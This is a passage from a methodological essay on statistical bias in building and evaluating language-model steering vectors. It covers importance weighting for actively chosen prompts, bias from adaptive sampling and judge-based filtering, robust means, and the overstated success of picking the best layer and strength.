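It is safer to keep some randomly chosen prompts. Yan and colleagues combine old and new data by treating them all as draws from one mixture. If a researcher checks 20 random pairs and then 20 more split equally between the two kinds, the mixture is 65% ordinary and 35% emotional. The weights are then moderate, at 1.23 for ordinary pairs and 0.57 for emotional ones, and the effective sample size is 91% of the 40 pairs checked.

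### Weights for a rule that keeps changing

In real active learning, the selection probabilities change after every label, and the learner never picks the same prompt twice. Dividing by the probability of selection is then not enough to remove the bias. Farquhar and colleagues derived weights that do remove it. Let N be the size of the pool, M the number of labelled points, and q_m the probability with which the rule selected the m-th point from those that remained. The weight of that point is

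v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q_m) − 1]

and the estimate is the weighted sum of the losses divided by M. If the rule selects uniformly, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. The weights also become 1 when M = N, because the researcher has then labelled the whole pool.

In the flattery example, N is 100, M is 20, and every step is equally likely to select an ordinary prompt or an emotional one. The first prompt selected has a weight of 1.48 if it is ordinary and 0.52 if it is emotional. By the twentieth, the weights are about 1.75 and 0.25, because fewer emotional prompts remain and each is more likely to be selected. Over the whole run, the weights average about 1.6 and 0.4.

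Farquhar and colleagues proved that the estimate is unbiased for a fixed model's average loss over the population. They also proved that its error goes to zero as M and the pool grow in proportion, if the loss has a finite second moment and no remaining point's probability becomes too small. The unbiasedness doesn't depend on what the loss measures, so it should also hold for each coordinate of a paired activation difference. The weighted average would then be an unbiased estimate of the direction.

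The guarantee requires every remaining prompt to have some chance of selection. A rule that always picks the highest-scoring prompt gives every other prompt a probability of zero, and weighting cannot correct for prompts that could never be chosen. The usual fix is either to choose at random some of the time or to turn the scores into probabilities, and in both cases to record the probability of each choice.

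### When removing the bias makes a model worse

Farquhar and colleagues then trained models with the corrected loss. In linear regression on data with a curved trend, the correction clearly improved predictions, although it made the loss estimate noisier. In image classification using Bayesian neural networks with about 80,000 parameters, predictions were about the same or slightly worse with the correction, even in settings where the corrected loss estimate had less bias and variance than the uncorrected one.

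They attribute this to two biases that had been cancelling out. A flexible model fits its training data better than new data, so its training loss is too low. Active learning selects unusually hard examples, which makes the loss too high. Correcting only the second bias therefore leaves the loss too low. In linear regression there was little overfitting to offset, so the correction helped.

A difference of means behaves like linear regression here, because every prompt moves the whole vector and nothing in the calculation would offset the turn from 31 to 56 degrees. With thousands of coordinates the random error may be large, but it averages to zero, so it can't cancel a systematic turn. A researcher who selects prompts adaptively and then averages their activations should use the weights.

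The answer for a linear probe depends on the number of coordinates and on whether the model is correct:

- A probe with a few coordinates and many labels behaves like linear regression. If no straight boundary fits the whole population, the sample determines which compromise the probe finds, so weighting helps.
- If the logistic model is correct, selection by activation leaves no bias to remove in large samples, and importance weights mostly add variance.
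- With a weak penalty, a probe with 3,000 coordinates and 200 labels ends up near the widest-gap direction whatever positive weights the examples have, so the correction has almost no effect.

The last two cases follow from the theory of logistic regression; Farquhar and colleagues did not test probes on language models. They advise using the correction when evaluating a finished model. Overfitting no longer matters at that stage, so the correction does little harm and usually helps.

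### Averages that influence their own sample size

The emotional prompts distorted the direction because there were too many of them, although the average for each kind of prompt was still correct. Those averages can be wrong too if earlier results determine how many prompts of each kind the researcher collects. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that they are too low on average if the rule for choosing the next prompt meets two conditions. The first is that a higher average for one kind never makes the rule less likely to choose that kind again. The second is that when the rule does not choose a kind, that kind's results do not affect which of the others it chooses.

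They give an example with three observations, which we can apply to steering. Suppose steering succeeds on half of all prompts about poems and half of all prompts about business plans. The researcher tests one prompt of each kind, then a third prompt from whichever kind did better, choosing poems in a tie. The table shows the expected average success rate after the third test.

| First two results | Third prompt | Poems | Business plans |
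|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | Poem | 0.25 | 0 |
| Only the plan succeeds | Business plan | 0 | 0.75 |
| Only the poem succeeds | Poem | 0.75 | 0 |
| Both succeed | Poem | 0.75 | 1 |
| Average of the four cases | | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Both averages are below the true rate of 0.5, although the researcher kept every result. A first result that is high by chance usually leads to another test, which pulls the average back towards 0.5, but a low one often gets no further test to correct it. Weighting the two kinds by their shares of the population would not help, since both averages are too low.

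*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) shows that the bias persists with a milder rule. Two groups have the same mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The experimenter splits the first half of the observations equally, then gives 90% of the rest to the group with the higher average. With 100 observations, the leading group's average is about 0.11 at the halfway point and the other's is about −0.11. By the end, the averages are about 0.04 and −0.09. Each group is equally likely to lead at the halfway point, so its expected final average is roughly −0.03.

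The direction of the bias depends on what the experimenter adapts. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, call the message of Nie and colleagues misleading for practitioners, because it covers only a fixed group at a fixed time. They proved that the bias of a group's average is

−Cov(average, number of observations) / E[number of observations]

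Sampling a group more when it does well biases its average downwards, because the covariance is positive. If the researcher instead stops early when the group does well, the covariance is negative and the average is too high. For example, if steering works on half of all prompts and a researcher tests prompts until the first success, the observed success rate will be 69% on average. Reporting whichever group did best also biases the result upwards.

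A researcher estimating a behavioural direction runs this risk by comparing activation differences across topics and then collecting more pairs on the topics with the largest differences. Each topic's average would then tend to be too small along the direction used for the comparison, which could turn the final vector away from that direction. This is an inference from the theorem, and the effect would shrink if every topic had many pairs.

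### Correcting adaptive averages

Nie and colleagues tested several corrections in simulations with two or five groups and 8 to 40 observations in total. The uncorrected averages were too low by 0.25 to 0.37 standard deviations.

| Correction | Mean squared error compared with the plain average |
|---|---|
| Data splitting | 101% to 135% |
| Inverse-probability weights | 244% to 399% |
| Conditional maximum likelihood | 40% to 99% |

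Data splitting takes two observations at each step, using one to decide what to sample next and the other for the estimate. This removes the bias but leaves half of the data out of the estimate. Inverse-probability weights also remove the bias but greatly increase the variance. Conditional maximum likelihood finds the means that best explain the data, given which samples the sampling rule selected. It had the smallest errors, but the researcher has to know the rule and add random noise to its decisions.

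Splitting is the obvious choice for activations, because running a second prompt on the same topic takes little compute. For steered generations, it would double the most compute-intensive step. Hadad and colleagues instead start from inverse-probability weights and give less influence to observations made when a group had little chance of selection. They proved that the resulting estimate is approximately normal in large samples, so ordinary confidence intervals work. The proof requires known selection probabilities and enough observations from every group.

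Hadad and colleagues trace the bias of the plain average to its denominator, the number of observations in the group, which depends on the results. The estimator of Farquhar and colleagues divides by M, which the researcher fixes in advance. Its guarantee therefore still holds when the rule uses the labels of earlier prompts, as long as it uses only labels already collected.

### Searching over layers and strengths

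Steering researchers already choose adaptively when they tune a vector. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have often computed candidate vectors at many layers and token positions, then picked by hand the one with the strongest or most interpretable effect. Because this choice follows no recorded rule, nobody can calculate the probabilities needed for a correction.

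Robertson and colleagues automated the search. Each trial adds a vector at one layer and one strength while the model answers 100 questions, and a judge rates the answers for the behaviour and for coherence. The trial's score is the average of the two ratings. An algorithm called a tree-structured Parzen estimator then compares the settings of the best trials with those of the rest and proposes a new setting that resembles the best ones. A search with 50 trials covers about 7% of the more than 700 combinations of layer and strength for Llama 3.3 70B.

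In Gemma 3 27B, this search did better than a regular grid within about 15 trials on average. The comparison somewhat favours the adaptive search because the grid tested only strengths of 1, 2 and 3 at every fifth layer, while 8 of the 20 best settings the team reports for this model had a strength above 3.

Searching only the 15 layers with the most consistent activation differences saved an average of 5.5 trials in reaching 95% of the best score, or about 25 minutes at the speed of Gemma 3 27B. But a researcher doesn't know the best score until the search ends, so the saving depends on a good rule for stopping early.

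Like any rule that gives some options no chance of selection, the restriction can also exclude the best ones. For a persona obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge in Gemma 2 2B, the best layers were 24 and 25, which were not among the 15, and the search lost 9.1 points. Robertson and colleagues found that such failures were more common when activations from the prompt and from the response ranked the layers differently. In those cases they searched the top 15 layers from both rankings, which reduced the number of combinations of model and concept that lost more than a point from eight to four. They measured this improvement on the same 60 combinations that had revealed the problem.

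The search also scored every setting on the same 100 questions, so its best score is probably optimistic.

### Active selection of steering prompts

A limited literature search found no study that uses active learning to choose elicitation prompts for a steering vector. The closest method that uses steering results is a pilot test by Robertson and colleagues for deciding whether to drop instruction pairs. When some of their five pairs gave directions that disagreed with the others, they built a second vector without those pairs and compared the two vectors at ten matched settings. They kept the second vector only if coherence did not fall and its advantage grew with steering strength. They kept it for 6 of the 60 combinations. The largest gain was 3.2 points, for hallucination in Gemma 2 2B, and the other gains were between 0 and 1.6. The pilot added about 12 trials per concept, or 1,200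 steered answers.

In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) select examples from a pool without adapting to results. They propose building a refusal vector from the examples developers used to fine-tune the model. When those examples are not public, they rank other examples by membership scores, which estimate how likely it is that the model saw each one in training, and keep those with the highest scores. They proved that this reduces bias if the scores favour real training examples and the selection does not change the mean activation of the training examples or of the others. If half the pool comes from the training data, and the selection keeps 80% of those examples and 10% of the rest, the bias falls to 22% of its original size.

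The condition about means is hard to meet, because a score that favours certain topics or styles would violate it, as favouring emotional prompts did. The evidence that training data matters is also mixed. Bodin and colleagues built vectors from seven datasets and measured the share of prompts on which at least one tested strength produced the intended change.

| Source of the vector | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
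|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, in Tülu's training data | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| WildJailbreak, in Tülu's training data | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| CoCoNot, in Tülu's training data | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| CoCoNot, examples left out of training | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 0.730 | 0.667 |

Tülu's training data did better on average than the other data, but HH-RLHF beat two of the three training datasets. The CoCoNot examples left out of Tülu's training worked as well as those included in it. The datasets ranked in almost the same order in Llama, which is not known to have trained on any of them, so their content probably matters more than whether the model trained on them.

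In Tülu, vectors from the examples with the highest membership scores beat those from the lowest-scoring examples, but were only competitive with vectors from random subsets of the same size. In Llama, the vectors from the highest-scoring examples steered worse than vectors from random subsets.

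## Keeping only the prompts that produced the behaviour

Bodin and colleagues ranked examples by how likely the model was to have trained on them. Many researchers instead use outcome filtering, which keeps an example only if the model's response showed or lacked the behaviour as intended.

### Judges and thresholds

For flattery, the procedure looks like this:

1. Write several system prompts that tell the model to flatter and several that tell it to be candid.
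2. Combine each of them with a list of questions and let the model answer.
3. Have a judge model rate every answer.
4. Discard the answers that don't match their instructions, and compute the difference of means from the rest.

Studies differ mainly in the last step. *Persona Matters* (2026), which follows a procedure by Chen and colleagues, keeps a response only if the judge gives it at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026), the judge removes incoherent completions and those that don't fit the intended behaviour. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), Hahm, Jin and colleagues generated 500 answers for each side of a behaviour and judged each answer separately.

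Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, combined 50 moral dilemmas with instructions to answer altruistically or not, and kept a pair of answers only if the altruistic one scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50.

The filter can be very selective. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had models play 275 roles, such as a jester or an oracle, and collected 1,200 responses for each. A judge sorted the responses into full role-playing, partial role-playing and no role-playing. They discarded the last group and computed a separate vector from each of the other two if that group had at least ten responses, so some vectors could come from fewer than 1% of a role's responses.

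### What filtering repairs

Some prompts don't produce the intended behaviour. A model told to flatter may give an ordinary answer, and including that answer in the average shrinks the mean difference. Suppose that in 30% of pairs the "flattering" answer is, on average, no different from the candid one. If the mean difference in the other pairs is δ, the overall mean is 0.7δ, which is shorter than δ but points in the same direction.

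Dilution also makes that direction harder to estimate, because each pair contains about as much noise as before but less signal. If the noise-to-signal ratio r is 31 among the successful pairs, the researcher needs about 270 unfiltered pairs for the estimate to have a cosine of 0.9 with δ. With a perfect filter, the researcher can start with about 190 pairs, of which roughly 130 survive.

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* when they deliberately damaged training data. Replacing some of their 800 pairs with random strings of characters shortened the difference of means but barely changed its angle. Swapping the positive and negative answers in a share ε of the pairs also mostly shortened it, because the mean difference goes from δ to (1 − 2ε)δ. Steering still mostly worked with 10–20% of the pairs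 damaged. They had tuned the steering strength on the undamaged vector, and they note that retuning it could undo almost all of the harm from swapped answers.

Failures do more harm if they have something in common. Let δ be (2, 0), and suppose that in the failed 30% the model refuses to flatter, which puts the activation at (0, 2) relative to the candid mean. The unfiltered estimate is then

0.7(2, 0) + 0.3(0, 2) = (1.4, 0.6)

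which is 23 degrees off. If a judge keeps 95% of the flattering answers and 10% of the refusals, only 4% of the remaining answers are refusals, and the error falls to less than 3 degrees.

The bias-reduction proposition of Bodin and colleagues gives the general formula. Let π be the share of wanted examples in a class, t the share of them that the selection keeps, and f the share of unwanted examples that it keeps. Selection multiplies the bias of the class mean by

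f / (πt + (1 − π)f)

which is 0.1/0.695, or 14%, in this example. Bodin and colleagues derived the formula for training examples mixed with other data, but the algebra is the same for successes mixed with failures. It assumes that selection preserves the mean of each group. The flattering answers that the judge keeps must therefore have the same mean activation as all the flattering answers, and a score threshold usually violates this condition.

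### How a threshold turns the direction

Suppose that every positive response shows the behaviour, but to a varying degree. Let the positive activations be Gaussian with mean μ₊ and covariance Σ, and keep those whose score u·h exceeds a threshold c. Among responses with a given score, the average activation is

E[h | u·h] = μ₊ + Σu × (u·h − u·μ₊)/(u′Σu)

so it moves along Σu as the score rises. Now average over the responses above the threshold. If the threshold is a standard deviations above the mean score, the retained scores average λ(a) = φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a)) standard deviations above it, where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the cumulative distribution. The mean of the retained activations is therefore

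E[h | u·h > c] = μ₊ + λ(a)Σu/√(u′Σu)

Selecting on u thus shifts the mean along Σu, which includes every coordinate that is correlated with the score.

For example, let the first coordinate be flattery and the second enthusiasm, each with a variance of 1 in both classes. Flattering and candid answers are equally enthusiastic on average, so the true difference is (2, 0). Within each class, however, the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.8. The judge scores only flattery, so u = (1, 0) and Σu = (1, 0.8). Keeping the top half of the positive answers gives a = 0 and λ = 0.80, and the difference of means becomes

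(2, 0) + 0.80(1, 0.8) = (2.80, 0.64)

which is 13 degrees off. If the researcher also keeps only the least flattering half of the candid answers, their mean moves the opposite way by the same amount. The difference is then (3.60, 1.28), which is 20 degrees off.

| Share of answers kept | Turn, filtering the positives only | Turn, filtering both classes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4° | 7° |
| 70% | 9° | 15° |
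| 50% | 13° | 20° |
| 10% | 20° | 27° |

This turn is a population gap, but a lenient threshold keeps it small. A score of 50 out of 100 may be lenient if the instructions work well. Random errors by the judge also reduce it. If half of the variance in the scores were noise, keeping the top half of the positives would turn the direction by 10 degrees instead of 13.

Filtering also lengthens the vector, from 2 to 3.8 when the researcher keeps half of each class. At the same steering coefficient, the filtered vector moves the activation almost twice as far, so it can look better than the unfiltered one unless the researcher matches the vectors' lengths or side effects.

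Selection doesn't turn the vector if u is the discriminant direction Σ⁻¹δ, because then Σu = δ and selection only lengthens the vector. In the example, this score subtracts 0.8 points of enthusiasm for each point of flattery. A judge told to ignore enthusiasm would still reward it indirectly, because more flattering answers are also more enthusiastic.

A researcher may define the positive class as answers that score above the threshold. The retained answers are then the right sample, and (2.80, 0.64) has no bias. But it is then a direction for strong flattery, which tends to be enthusiastic, and the researcher should define the target population in the same way.

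### Which questions pass

A filter can also change the mix of topics. Suppose half the pairs are about users' own work and half are about false statements. If 90% of the first kind pass the filter but only 30% of the second, three-quarters of the remaining pairs are about users' work. In the earlier example, that mix moved the estimate from (2, 3) to (3, 2.5), a turn of about 17 degrees.

Judging each answer separately can add a second error. If positive answers pass at the same rates as before but every negative answer passes, the two classes have different mixes of topics, and the difference of means includes a quarter of the difference between the two topics. Filtering whole pairs, as Sun and Zhang did, avoids this error. Weighting each topic by its share of the target population corrects both errors, as long as some answers on every topic pass.

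### Behaviour outside the judge's score

Anything that raises the judge's rating can enter the vector, including wording that has little to do with how the model acts. Sun and Zhang used GPT-4.1-mini both to filter the training answers and to rate the steered ones. Strong steering towards altruism tripled the ratings in a game about making amends, but raised the money the model offered by only half. Steering towards forgiveness raised the ratings, but made the model's choices in several games less forgiving. Filtering is only one possible cause of these mismatches, but they show why the final test needs a measure other than the judge that filtered the training data.

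A vector can also produce a behaviour that the filter didn't check for. Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5 9B on documents about a fictional character who loves owls and acacia trees, then built a vector for owl preference from filtered answers about favourite animals. At the best layer and strength, steering with this vector made the model name the acacia as its favourite tree in 6 of 10 answers. The effect remained, in at most 7 of 10 answers, after they removed the vector's overlap with a separate acacia vector. A vector built from the same answers never had this effect in the model without the fine-tuning, so a judge could not have predicted it by reading the answers.

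### Agreement that rises by construction

A researcher could keep the pairs whose activation differences agree with the mean, instead of judging responses. Directional agreement is associated with better steering, but this filter raises agreement whether or not it improves the direction.

If every difference dᵢ is scaled to length 1 and v is the mean of the scaled differences, their average cosine with v is the average of dᵢ·v/‖v‖, which equals ‖v‖. Discarding the pairs with the lowest cosines leaves differences with a larger average component along v, so their mean is longer than v. The length of this new mean is the new agreement, so agreement rises.

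The proof holds even if the pairs have nothing in common. With 100 random directions in 60 dimensions, keeping the half that agree best with the mean raises agreement from about 0.10 to 0.23. With the four flattery pairs, dropping the essay raises agreement from 0.92 to 0.98 and rotates the direction by 11 degrees.

The choice of pairs to discard is also partly arbitrary. Agreement depends on which candid answer is paired with each flattering one, as Braun points out, so shuffling the candid answers could change which flattering ones the filter discards.

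*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) reports measurements of the same problem, with a filter on candidate vectors instead of prompts. One of the filter's criteria measured how consistently a vector steered. Randomly chosen vectors that passed the filter scored higher than the difference of means in five of the seven combinations of model and layer where any passed. To learn whether filtering has improved a direction, the researcher has to measure agreement, or preferably steering, on new, unfiltered pairs.

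### Ranking refusal examples by a score

Bodin and colleagues measured how far selection moves a real direction. They pooled their seven refusal datasets and ranked the examples by membership score. The table uses four such scores:

- Gap compares each token of the response with the token the model considered most likely.
- Min-K%++ looks at the least likely fifth of the tokens, after adjusting for how uncertain the model was at each point.
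- The consensus score averages the ranks from several scores.
- The twin score compares the model with a copy trained without the safety data. No such copy was available for Llama.

For each score, they built one vector from the 128 highest-ranked refusals and the 128 highest-ranked compliant answers, and another from the lowest-ranked ones. They compared these with vectors from ten random subsets of the same size and from the whole pool. As before, a prompt counts as a success if any tested strength had the intended effect.

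| Examples | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, top 128 | 0.979 | 0.885 |
| Gap, bottom 128 | 0.973 | 0.937 |
| Min-K%++, top 128 | 0.974 | 0.489 |
| Min-K%++, bottom 128 | 0.941 | 0.915 |
| Consensus, top 128 | 0.979 | 0.837 |
| Consensus, bottom 128 | 0.959 | 0.933 |
| Twin, top 128 | 0.974 | – |
| Twin, bottom 128 | 0.954 | – |
| Random subsets, mean and range | 0.966 (0.949 to 0.981) | 0.943 (0.929 to 0.965) |
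| Whole pool | 0.973 | 0.950 |

In Tülu, the best selection scored 0.014 higher than the average random subset, with a 95% interval from −0.001 to 0.029. The random average was already within 0.034 of the maximum score of 1, so the experiment could hardly have detected a large benefit. Still, one of the ten random subsets scored higher than every selected one. In Llama, selected subsets scored between 0.058 and 0.454 lower than random ones, and the lowest-ranked examples did better than the highest-ranked ones on all three scores.

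Bodin and colleagues then tested the assumption behind their proposition. Within each dataset, they built vectors from the highest-scoring third of the examples, the lowest-scoring third, and random thirds, and found that selecting by score moved the means. In Tülu, the vector from a random third typically had a cosine of 0.99 with the whole dataset's vector, while the averages for the selected thirds ranged from 0.89 to 0.98. In Llama, the selected thirds ranged from 0.85 to 0.97.

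It also moved the two classes by different amounts. In Llama, the third of refusals that Min-K%++ ranked highest were 1.53 standard deviations closer to the compliant side than the third it ranked lowest, while the compliant answers differed by only 0.10. Under the Gaussian model above, that gap in the refusals implies a correlation of about −0.7 between the score and the refusal direction. d′ was 1.99 for the top third of the dataset, compared with 2.75 for the whole. In Tülu, by contrast, selecting by how well the text compresses favoured the clearest refusals and raised d′ from 3.29 to 3.57.

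The membership scores partly reflected style. For refusals, they separated Tülu's training data from the rest with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.97, but response length alone reached 0.81. When the examples came from the same source and had similar responses, the scores did little better than chance. On one dataset, Tülu refused 91% of the refusal prompts that a length-adjusted twin score ranked highest and 80% of those it ranked lowest, so ranking by membership also partly filtered for prompts that Tülu refused.

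The worst result in the table, 0.489, also reflects an imbalance between source datasets. The top Min-K%++ selection for Llama contained 29 refusals and 74 compliant answers from one dataset, and 41 refusals and 5 compliant answers from another. Its vector therefore captured the difference between the datasets as well as the difference between refusing and complying. Its cosine similarity with the whole pool's vector was 0.65, compared with 0.97 for random subsets.

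Selecting prompts can rotate the vector without weakening steering. Some selected vectors in Tülu had a cosine of only 0.81 with the whole pool's vector, a rotation of about 36 degrees, and steered as well as vectors from random subsets. When Anderson and colleagues rotated directions deliberately, steering declined with the angle, but the results varied widely between runs. A rotation of 13 or 20 degrees may therefore have little effect on steering success and matter more for the vector's other effects. Researchers who filter by outcome can check this in the same way, by comparing the filtered vector with vectors from random subsets of the same size.

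### Graded labels

A hard cut treats scores of 49 and 51 as opposites and scores of 51 and 99 as equal. One alternative is to weight each activation by its score. If w is the weight, the mean of the positive activations shifts by

Cov(w, h)/E[w]

and a hard cut is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1. Weighting therefore doesn't remove the turn. Suppose that the judge's ratings of flattering answers have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 15, and the rest of the example is unchanged. Weighting answers by their ratings turns the direction by 4.4 degrees. A cut at 50 keeps 91% of the answers and turns it by 3.8 degrees, while a cut at 70 turns it by 13. Graded weights are gentler than a strict threshold, but no better than a lenient one.

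Outcome filtering sometimes gives prompts graded weights without the researcher intending it. If the researcher samples several responses to one prompt and reads the activation at the prompt's last token, every response has the same activation. Discarding the failed responses then weights the prompt by its success rate.

Graded labels can also replace 0 and 1 when fitting a direction by regression. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* reports a test on 512 concepts. For each concept, 200 of the 400 prompts began with an instruction meant to activate it, such as to play someone with a particular fear. The instruction affects the answers to some questions much more than others. A model playing someone afraid of snakes will answer a question about fears differently, but may still say that the sky is blue.

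The method labelled each prompt by the attention from a chosen token to the instruction, a measure of how strongly the model used the instruction at that point. Prompts without an instruction were labelled 0. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering succeeded for 78% of concepts when the labels were only 0 or 1, and for more than 90% when they were graded. Both results used a nonlinear fitting method, but graded labels also improved linear regression. This is good evidence that prompts differ in how strongly they elicit a concept, and that accounting for the difference can improve a fitted direction. But the comparison was with giving every instructed prompt the same label, so it doesn't show that grading works better than discarding the weakest prompts. Attention is also only a proxy for whether the response shows the concept.

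### Robust means

Robust estimators limit the influence of unusual activations without requiring anyone to judge the responses. Anderson and colleagues had the most success with a method by Lee and Valiant. It uses the ordinary mean to locate the centre of the data, gives points outside a central region less weight the further away they are, and averages again. If the activations are scattered symmetrically around their mean, the mean doesn't change. An outcome filter moves the mean because it removes one side of the distribution.

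Anderson and colleagues tested the method on six behaviours in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. It had almost no effect on steering when the data was undamaged. With up to 30% random text, the resulting vector steered as well as one computed from the undamaged pairs alone. It steered almost as well when answers were swapped instead, and in that case the method mainly restored the vector's length.

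Results were mixed when the contamination consisted of pairs for another behaviour, which resembles the cluster of refusals in the earlier example. If the two behaviours had roughly opposite directions, the robust mean removed most of the contamination. If their directions were similar, it could make the estimate worse. For example, the original directions for seeking wealth and seeking power had a cosine of 0.77. When power-seeking pairs contaminated the wealth-seeking data, the robust mean misclassified some of the wealth-seeking examples as outliers and ended up closer to the power-seeking direction than the ordinary mean did.

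Most of the other robust estimators gave almost the same result as the ordinary mean, and some often found no outliers. Anderson and colleagues suggest this was because the activations were not Gaussian enough and had more dimensions than there were examples. Using about 8,000 pairs instead of 800 did not change the results much, so small samples are not the whole explanation. Computing a robust mean of the paired differences was usually worse than computing one for each class.

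A robust mean also relies on most of the responses showing the behaviour. If only ten of a role's 1,200 responses showed it, a robust mean would treat those ten as outliers, and only a judge could find them.

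## How picking the best performer overstates steering success

To find the best layer and strength, Robertson and colleagues scored every setting on the same 100 questions. The winning score reflects both how well the setting works and how lucky it was on those questions. Optimism is the amount by which the winning score exceeds the score expected from the same setting on fresh prompts.

Selection can overstate success in three other ways. Researchers may test only on kinds of prompt chosen because steering works on them. They may leave out behaviours they failed to steer. Or they may count a prompt as a success if any of several steering strengths works on it.

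### Why selection alone does no harm

Let D be everything a researcher looked at while choosing, and let c be the choice, meaning one vector at one layer and one strength. The researcher then runs c on m new prompts x₁, …, xₘ, drawn from the target population independently of D. Write s(x, c) for the score on prompt x and S(c) for the average score over the target population. Once D is known, c is fixed, so

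E[(s(x₁, c) + … + s(xₘ, c))/m | D] = S(c)

The number of candidates doesn't appear in this equation. A researcher can try ten thousand vectors, or stop searching whenever the results look good, and the chosen vector's score on fresh prompts will still be right on average. That score may be low, because the search may have picked a poor candidate.

The guarantee has four conditions, and each kind of overstatement breaks one of them:

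| Condition | What breaks it | Do more test prompts help? |
|---|---|---|
| The test prompts are independent of the choice | Scoring the winner on the prompts that chose it | Yes |
| The test prompts come from the target population | Testing only on kinds of prompt selected as steerable | No |
| The results cover every behaviour in the claim | Dropping behaviours that would not steer | No |
| One setting is fixed before the test | Counting success at any of several strengths | No |

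New test prompts may still not be independent of the prompts used to pick the winner. Suppose that half of the variance in a candidate's error comes from the templates behind the questions. If the researcher writes new questions from the same templates, the winner's score will still be overstated by half as much, on average, as it was in the original selection. Testing several finalists on a fresh test set and reporting the best is another round of selection, so that score will also tend to be too high.

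Picking the best performer can also overstate success if the score doesn't measure the behaviour well. If a judge model scores exclamation marks as flattery, a search will favour vectors that produce them, and the same judge will still overrate those vectors on fresh prompts.

### The expected score of a lucky winner

Suppose that 20 candidate settings all have a true success rate of 0.30, and that a researcher scores each on 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of

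σ = √(0.3 × 0.7/100) = 0.046

The highest of 20 independent standard normal values averages 1.87, so the winning score averages about 0.30 + 1.87 × 0.046 = 0.386. This is 0.086 too high, even though the candidates are equally good.

In practice the candidates answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for one vector tends to be hard for the rest. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, each error is the sum of a common part with variance ρσ² and a separate part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The common part raises or lowers every score together, so it averages to zero and has no influence on which candidate wins. That leaves

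optimism ≈ m_K × σ√(1 − ρ)

where m_K is the expected maximum of K independent standard normal values. With ρ = 0.8, the optimism for 20 candidates falls from 0.086 to 0.038.

| Candidates | 100 questions, independent errors | 100 questions, ρ = 0.8 | 400 questions, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.026 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.053 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 0.086 | 0.038 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 0.115 | 0.051 | 0.026 |

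Going from 20 candidates to 100 adds only about a third to the optimism, while using four times as many questions halves it.

Equally good candidates are the worst case. If one candidate is much better than the others, it will usually win whether or not it is lucky. For two candidates whose true success rates differ by Δ, the winner's optimism is

τφ(Δ/τ), where τ = σ√(2(1 − ρ))

Here τ is the standard error of the difference between the two scores and φ is the standard normal density. With independent errors and the same σ, the optimism is 0.026 when Δ = 0 and only 0.002 when Δ = 0.15. Searching on the test questions may therefore explain a difference between methods that is about as small as the optimism, but it usually can't explain a large one.

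### Settings chosen on separate questions

Ye and colleagues reported the best score from a search over source layers, steering layers and strengths. They then checked their main comparisons on held-out questions by randomly splitting the questions into validation and test sets five times. For each split, they chose all three settings on the validation questions and measured success on the test questions.

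For each of the two procedures, the table shows how much the success rate rises when reading the last token of a prompt instead of averaging over an answer alone. It also includes prompts that combine an instruction with worked examples.

| Source compared with answers alone | Settings chosen on the reported questions | Settings chosen on separate questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, Llama | 0.217 | 0.198 | 9% |
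| Prompt only, Qwen | 0.313 | 0.287 | 8% |
| Prompt only, Gemma | 0.305 | 0.281 | 8% |
| Instruction and examples, Llama | 0.270 | 0.253 | 6% |
| Instruction and examples, Qwen | 0.447 | 0.414 | 7% |
| Instruction and examples, Gemma | 0.344 | 0.320 | 7% |

Ye and colleagues published the held-out gains but did not make this comparison. The other gains were calculated here by subtracting their overall success rates. The selection reduced the effect slightly but did not change the conclusion. The 95% intervals for all six held-out gains are well above zero, with a lowest limit of 0.147.

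The drop is less certain than the gain. Every gain in the first column is inside the 95% interval for its held-out counterpart, and the six rows are not independent because both sources in a model share a baseline. Choosing settings on fewer questions can also lead to worse settings, which may explain part of the drop.

We can also infer little from the drops about how much each success rate was overstated, because both sides of the comparison were the best results of a search and much of the overstatement cancels in the subtraction. It may not cancel completely, since a success rate near 0.5 has a larger standard error than one near 0.1, so the search probably inflated the prompt-only scores more. For one of the five ways of computing a vector, the team also tested a set of candidate vectors for each source and kept the best, which adds another round of selection. They acknowledge that their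 absolute scores may be higher than a single setting chosen in advance would achieve.

Some of the smaller reported differences are less certain. In Qwen, averaging over the prompt and answer scored 0.527, against 0.506 for the last token of the prompt. The 0.021 gap is about as large as the drops in the table, so the search could be the reason one source scored higher than the other. The held-out check did not include this pair.

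Changing the judge affected the measured gain more than changing the questions did. When a second judge model, Gemma 3 27B, rescored the outputs, the prompt-only gain was 0.208 in Llama, 0.221 in Qwen and 0.194 in Gemma. The Qwen and Gemma gains were about a third lower than under the original judge. Testing on held-out questions could not have revealed this drop, because the original judge scored both the validation and the test answers.

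### Vectors that passed on four situations

In the study of Kantian and utilitarian vectors, selection on a small set did change a conclusion. Besides testing whether each vector was specific to its framework, Xu and Sun applied a usefulness rule of the kind that steering studies often use. To pass, a vector had to meet all of these requirements on average:

- It raised the score for its own framework, and the score for applying that framework to the situation, by at least 1/12 (0.083) over the unsteered response.
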